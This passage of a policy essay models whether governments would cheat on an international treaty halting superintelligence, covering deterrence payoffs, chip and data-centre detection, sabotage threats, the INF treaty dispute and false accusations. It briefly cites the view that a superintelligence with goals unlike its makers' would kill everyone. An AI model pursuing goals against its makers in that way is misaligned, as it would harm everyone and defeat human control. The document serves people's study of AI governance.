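| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 64 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 55 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 40 | Break-even |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | −8 | No |

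If the chance of an effective response is only 0.3, even perfect detection doesn't deter the violator. Heavier penalties have a limited effect because the violator will probably escape them. When the chance of a penalty, q, is 0.24, the penalty, L, would have to triple to 150 before violating was no better than complying. Making compliance more attractive can also work. A government that got 65 from complying, perhaps through trade or a share in the benefits of safe AI, would do better than the 64 it could expect from cheating.

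The model leaves out the case where others detect the project and punish the government without stopping it. It also treats q as known, but a government has to guess it before starting.

### Whether superintelligence is a prize

The main disagreement is about how much a country would gain by building superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over rivals. Scher argues that a superintelligence whose goals differed from its makers' would kill them along with everyone else. On this view, building one would leave the country worse off, and a leader who accepted that would comply with a treaty even without monitoring.

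Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will to do so, and think even a 10% chance of extinction should be reason enough.

Whether the risk of extinction would be enough to deter a government depends on how its leader weighs extinction against success. Suppose controlled superintelligence is worth 100 to the government, but the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the leader counts extinction as a loss of 500, then V is 90 − 50 = 40, and cheating is no better than complying even when q is zero. Most people would surely count extinction as a much greater loss. But if the leader thinks the risk is 1%, the loss would have to be 5,900 to have the same effect, and no loss, however large, would deter a leader who thinks the risk is zero.

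A leader who believes superintelligence could cause extinction may still cheat out of fear that a rival will, because complying doesn't remove the risk if the rival builds it anyway. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the current race. They also expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

The model can include this suspicion. If q is 0.5, violating is worth 25 and complying is worth 40. But if complying is worth −20 when the rival secretly succeeds, a government that saw a 25% chance of this would value complying at only 25 (0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20), the same as violating. Any greater suspicion would make violating the better choice. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence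 themselves.

*AI 2040*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control, because an international arrangement could expose sensitive research, limit military development and weaken the Communist Party's authority. He also thinks Washington would reject a deal that let China catch up, while Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself estimates a chance of about 48% that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

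Friedman's main objection is that a government gains little from complying with a treaty it expects to keep it permanently in second place, so even a modest prize might tempt it to cheat. Deterrence depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence, so MIRI could be right about what superintelligence would do and still be wrong about how leaders would behave.

### The chance of detecting a secret project

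The chance of detecting a project is hard to quantify because published estimates mostly concern chips and buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has located facilities housing only about 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet linked to an owner, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

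AI Futures Project more optimistically estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But 1.5% of 20.2 million is still about 300,000 chips, enough for three clusters of 100,000 if one government controlled them all.

Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed every smaller one in the sample. The larger sites need cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

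These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government does try, others can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They add that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

A major power has more ways to hide a site than a small country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, including the servers around them. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate electricity on that scale, so a navy might be able to power a cluster without using the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only if demanding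 conditions were met, since large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Other states would find such a site much more easily during construction than afterwards, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and ships that lay power cables can be tracked.

A project's duration affects q as much as its size does. Suppose other states have a 10% chance of discovering a project in any given month (an invented rate). If building the site and training the model takes two years, they have a 92% chance of discovering it before it finishes. If the government already has a hidden cluster and needs only two months to train the model, the chance is 19%.

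A halt could also make a small secret project more valuable. A government with 100,000 hidden chips would probably fall behind companies training on far larger clusters, but it could take the lead if everyone else had stopped.

Detection might fail almost completely if researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* argued that if both governments knew such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. The deal would then hold only if each was worried enough to refrain anyway, which the participant called "a significantly higher bar" than agreeing to a deal that both sides could verify.

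### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that detects a project must still be willing to act against it. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposed system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would intervene because a state with superintelligence could undermine their security if it kept control of the system, and everyone's if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and the threat alone may be enough to deter it.

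This argument doesn't require rivals to share MIRI's view of the danger. A government that saw superintelligence as hugely valuable would be more tempted to cheat, but also more determined to stop anyone else from getting it.

It is hard to see enough of a rival's AI work in time to respond. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress reliably than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may emerge by default, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that stopping AI development by force also assumes that there is some level of progress that others can detect and interrupt, and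 that interrupting development at that level would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

A treaty could help states judge when to respond. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI development has no obvious point at which a rival must act. A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at least gives every state the same threshold to monitor, even if nobody knows how far above it the danger begins.

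Sabotage may also become less useful. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as "dangerously unstable". Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival used a lead in AI to gain an insurmountable advantage. They think the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into a workable system of deterrence. The original proposal included placing data centres in remote areas, where an attack would not kill civilians, and improving communication between the rivals.

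A superpower would probably want to respond to a breach, but it is less certain that it would attack another nuclear power. Suppose American leaders thought a Chinese training run had a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, but that bombing the data centre had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. If they considered the two outcomes about equally bad, they might well hold back. A cyberattack would presumably carry a lower risk of war, so it matters a lot whether cyberattacks would still work.

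The *AI 2040* scenario tries to make the threat to destroy a rival's chips more credible by placing Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could reach them more easily. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no decision procedures. The rivals would then know how to destroy each other's chips but would not have agreed on how to settle a dispute before doing so.

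### How two nuclear powers answered alleged breaches

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended as scheduled in 2001.

The United States raised concerns about a new Russian cruise missile privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly a year later. Russia responded by claiming that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. In late 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own, and in December 2018 its NATO allies endorsed the finding that Russia was in breach.

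The following month Russia displayed the missile's launch container and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit. Visitors couldn't check that figure by looking at a container, and American officials stayed away. By then, according to the United States, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missiles. The American missile test that August used the same type of launcher that Russia had complained about, and Russian officials said this proved their complaint was justified.

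According to the United States, detection worked, but the response was slow and didn't make Russia give up the missile. In the model, q would have been close to zero. The case suggests that major powers may respond weakly even when they are confident that a rival has cheated.

The missile case is an imperfect guide to AI, however, because a few dozen extra missiles didn't threaten to overturn the balance of power. A government that thought a rival's training run could produce superintelligence might act much more forcefully.

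### False accusations

A government that acts forcefully may be acting on a false accusation. In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and the ship spent weeks waiting at sea. About six weeks after the accusation, Saudi and Chinese inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise. A government with only 58 days to stop a training run might not wait six weeks for an inspection.

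Over a long halt, mistakes like this would be likely. Suppose the United States and China each have a 5% chance per year of mistaking an innocent site for a forbidden project. Over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* envisages, the chance of at least one mistake is 87%. If the two countries act on false alarms as readily as on real ones, a response rate of 30% gives a 45% chance that one of them acts against an innocent site. A response rate of 90%, which deterred violations in the model, raises this to 84%. Even if the response were only minor sabotage, it would be directed at a nuclear power that had complied with the treaty.

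False alarms also weaken deterrence. If q is 0.5, violating is worth 25 and complying is worth 40 without false alarms. The chance of being punished despite complying lowers that 40, and once the chance exceeds one in six, violating becomes the better choice.

Making data centres easy to destroy could increase the danger. Friedman argues that deliberately vulnerable sites would invite pre-emptive attacks, seizure, sabotage, or hasty destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because a country that waits to check a warning can still retaliate from its submarines. A government that hesitated to protect its foreign data centres, however, might lose them.

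The drafters could give both sides more time by letting an accused government cut the power to a suspected site until inspectors arrived. The accuser could confirm the shutdown from outside and would have less reason to rush. An ordinary data centre would lose fairly little from a few days without power, but a government would be much less willing to switch off a military command centre, where a mistaken attack would be most likely to start a war.
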